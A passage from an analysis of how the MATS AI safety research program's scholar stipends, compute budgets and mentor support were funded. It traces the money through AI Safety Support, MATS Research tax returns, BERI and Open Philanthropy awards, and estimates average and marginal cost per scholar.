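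MATS told applicants the same thing more than a year later, in its *Frequently Asked Questions* for the winter 2026 program, which had an application deadline of 2 October. It said that it "cannot provide any funding" itself and that AI Safety Support was offering $14,400. It told scholars to treat the money, for tax purposes, as a private grant from "AI Safety Support, not MATS". Some other answers still described summer 2025, but MATS must have revised the stipend answer for the newer program, because $14,400 is 12 weeks' pay at $30 an hour and the summer program lasted only ten weeks.

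The amounts are also consistent with this. The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 scholars. At $30 an hour, ten full-time weeks comes to $12,000 per scholar, or $756,000 in total if all took part full-time. Another $115,200 went to 24 people who took a preliminary course with Neel Nanda, a mentor from Google DeepMind, at $4,800 each. Open Philanthropy awarded AI Safety Support $732,631 for that cohort, which would have covered 84% of the combined $871,200.

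MATS had cut the rate from $40 an hour after surveying alumni, who on average would have taken part for $13.50. It estimated that the cut made room for about 18 more scholars. At the old rate, $871,200 would have paid for the 24 trainees and about 45 scholars, 18 fewer than the actual cohort. MATS therefore seems to have counted only stipends in its estimate, not housing or offices. That would make sense if the stipends came out of a separate budget.

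AI Safety Support's accounts are less conclusive. CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd* (2026) republishes figures from the Australian charity's filings with the country's charity regulator. In the 2023 financial year, the charity gave $4.7 million in grants, $4.6 million of that outside Australia. These are probably Australian dollars, which would put the overseas grants at about US$3 million. The charity's revenue had grown from $154,000 in 2021 to $5.7 million in 2023, while it had the equivalent of only 2.3 full-time staff.

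These figures are consistent with an Australian charity paying stipends to scholars in California, but they don't include the recipients' names or any data from 2024 onward. AI Safety Support is also a fiscal sponsor, so some of its grants may have been unrelated to MATS.

### Whether MATS Research could have paid some stipends

Most of the places in the return where stipends might appear are too small to contain them. MATS Research had only 27 employees over the whole year, so it cannot have put a cohort of 63 on its payroll. It recorded $143,856 in miscellaneous service fees as program expenses, enough for only about 12 stipends of $12,000.

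The exception is the $1,001,411 in "program specific expenses", which could have paid for 83 stipends, so the amount alone doesn't rule out that stipends were recorded there. But that would contradict what MATS told its scholars and the public, and MATS Research had other costs to record there, such as housing and computing.

BERI probably didn't pay many stipends either. Apart from its transfer to MATS Research, its grants for MATS that year came to about $111,600, enough for nine stipends.

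### The awards to AI Safety Support in 2024

Open Philanthropy awarded AI Safety Support $2,381,609 in May 2024 for MATS 6.0 and 7.0, the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts. This was 41% of Open Philanthropy's funding for the two cohorts, and the rest went to MATS Research. A $709,567 extension award in October brought AI Safety Support's total to $3,091,176, which was $164,734 more than MATS Research's total spending that year.

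Open Philanthropy did not itemise the May award, but it was probably for more than basic stipends. At $12,000 each, it would have paid for 198 scholars, whereas two cohorts the size of the previous one would have had 126. The difference, about $870,000, could reflect larger cohorts, payments to trainees, computing or AI Safety Support's own costs.

The October award was meant to let "up to 10 mentors and scholars" continue their research, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*. The award comes to about $71,000 per person if it supported ten people. Four months at the usual stipend rate would have cost $19,200 per person, so the award must have covered a longer period, higher pay or other research costs.

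### Scholars who raised their own money

Extension scholars were funded differently in 2024. Of the 63 scholars in the winter cohort, 36 continued their research from April to July. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* lists independent funding as a condition of entry, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. According to utilistrutil and colleagues, 42 scholars applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for this purpose and 30 succeeded. Extension scholars who worked from the London office were billed individually for using it.

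MATS did provide research managers, who meet scholars regularly and help them plan and finish their projects. The London team had grown to two people, the same number of employees MATS Research reported in Europe. If the return's unexplained alumni line includes the extension, it therefore more likely contains staff costs than stipends.

According to its current *Frequently asked questions*, MATS now arranges the extension funding itself, including a monthly stipend, housing and computing.

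### What scholars receive now, and from whom

The weekly stipend stayed at or near $1,200 for some time before MATS raised it for winter 2027.

| Program | Weekly stipend | Length | Total | Payer named by MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | $1,600 | 8 weeks | $12,800 | Not stated |
| Winter 2023–24 | $1,200 | 10 weeks | $12,000 | AI Safety Support |
| Winter 2026 | $1,200 | 12 weeks | $14,400 | AI Safety Support |
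| Autumn 2026 | $1,250 | 10 weeks | $12,500 | Not stated |
| Winter 2027 | $1,600 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | MATS |

The new rate only restores the weekly amount that scholars received in summer 2023, before allowing for inflation. The budget for compute, the computing power scholars need for their experiments, has grown faster. The 12-week program advertised in 2025 came with $12,000 of compute, or $1,000 a week. In 2026 MATS offered $2,000 a week, according to its *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. For the autumn program it also advertised these amounts by the month, as a $5,000 stipend and $8,000 of compute. Housing, meals and travel were extra.

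MATS now says it provides the stipend, and its tax advice to scholars no longer mentions AI Safety Support. The change must have happened between recruitment for winter 2026 and recruitment for winter 2027, which opened in August 2026. MATS has not announced a date, and it still describes the money only as a grant from "a non-profit entity". That entity is probably MATS Research, but no published accounts confirm this.

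Visa rules may explain both the old arrangement and the change. MATS used to direct scholars from abroad to the B-1 business visitor visa or the visa waiver program. Business visitors generally cannot take pay from a US source, but they can have their expenses covered. A US charity could therefore have housed and fed these scholars while an Australian one paid their stipends. MATS now provides J-1 exchange visas, which allow a US organisation to pay scholars. The visa explanation would fit MATS's earlier statement that it "cannot" fund scholars, but neither charity has given visas as the reason.

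If MATS Research has taken over the stipends, its 2026 return should show large grants to individuals for the first time. Part of the increase in its expenses would then be a cost that another charity used to report, rather than growth in the program.

### Mentors

It is unclear whether MATS pays its mentors. Its old and current answers to applicants don't mention mentor pay. utilistrutil and colleagues list "funding" among the things MATS provides to make mentoring easier, but this could mean funding for the mentors' scholars. When MATS asked mentors what they had gained, the most common answers were helping new researchers, getting experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety and advancing their own projects.

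Many mentors have other jobs. MATS listed 24 mentors for summer 2024, at least six of whom worked at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The October 2024 award to AI Safety Support is the clearest evidence of funding for mentors, but it was for continuing research in an extension, so it doesn't show that mentors receive a fee for supervising a cohort.

MATS Research probably did not pay most of its American mentors a substantial fee in 2024, though it could have paid a few mentors, or some based abroad. Its Form 990 lists $143,856 in miscellaneous service fees for the program. If all of that had gone to the summer mentors, they would have received about $6,000 each. MATS Research also reported only 13 information returns, the forms on which US organisations normally report payments of $600 or more to individual contractors.

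Mentoring takes up mentors' time, even if no charity pays for it. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said that taking on another scholar would have meant less time for their own projects. Employers of mentors with full-time jobs may in effect have paid for some of the time spent mentoring.

### What a scholar costs

In a fundraising post in late 2024, Kidd said MATS could support more scholars in summer 2025 at $35,000 each. He gave no breakdown. If that figure includes a ten-week stipend, the stipend would make up about a third of it.

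The $35,000 is a marginal cost, the cost of adding one more scholar to a program that is going ahead anyway. An extra scholar needs housing, meals, compute and some of a research manager's time, but not another executive director or audit. The average cost is the program's total spending, including these fixed costs, divided by the number of scholars, so it should normally be higher.

A rough calculation for 2024 requires the sizes of two cohorts. The winter cohort had 63 scholars. The size of the summer cohort is uncertain, so the calculation below assumes that it also had 63. This seems reasonable because MATS had supported 213 scholars by May 2024 and 527 by mid-2026, an average of 63 to 79 for each of the four or five cohorts in between.

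| Basis | Total | Per scholar (126) |
|---|---|---|
| MATS Research's 2024 expenses | $2,926,442 | $23,200 |
| Kidd's marginal figure | $4,410,000 | $35,000 |
| Expenses plus 2024 awards to AI Safety Support | $6,017,618 | $47,800 |
| The same plus BERI's other spending on MATS | $7,715,543 | $61,200 |

Based on the return alone, the average cost per scholar was a third less than the cost of an additional scholar. That would be very odd if the return covered the whole program, so it is further evidence that other charities paid a large share. Adding AI Safety Support's awards raises the average above the marginal cost, as expected. This would still hold with a summer cohort of 79. At $35,000 per scholar, the two cohorts would cost $4.97 million, which is between the return's expenses and the total including the awards.

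These averages don't reliably measure the cost per scholar, because they are based on awards rather than spending. AI Safety Support may have spent much of its 2024 money in 2025, when the winter 2024–25 cohort took place. It also received its award for the winter 2023–24 stipends in November 2023, so the table excludes that money even though those scholars did their research in 2024.

Matching the awards to cohorts gives a lower figure. If half of the May 2024 award was for the summer cohort, adding the November 2023 award for the winter cohort brings AI Safety Support's share for the two to about $1.92 million instead of $3.09 million. The average then falls to about $38,500, or $52,000 with BERI's spending. This estimate still mixes the calendar-year expenses of two charities with awards for particular cohorts, and it leaves out the grants that extension scholars raised for themselves.
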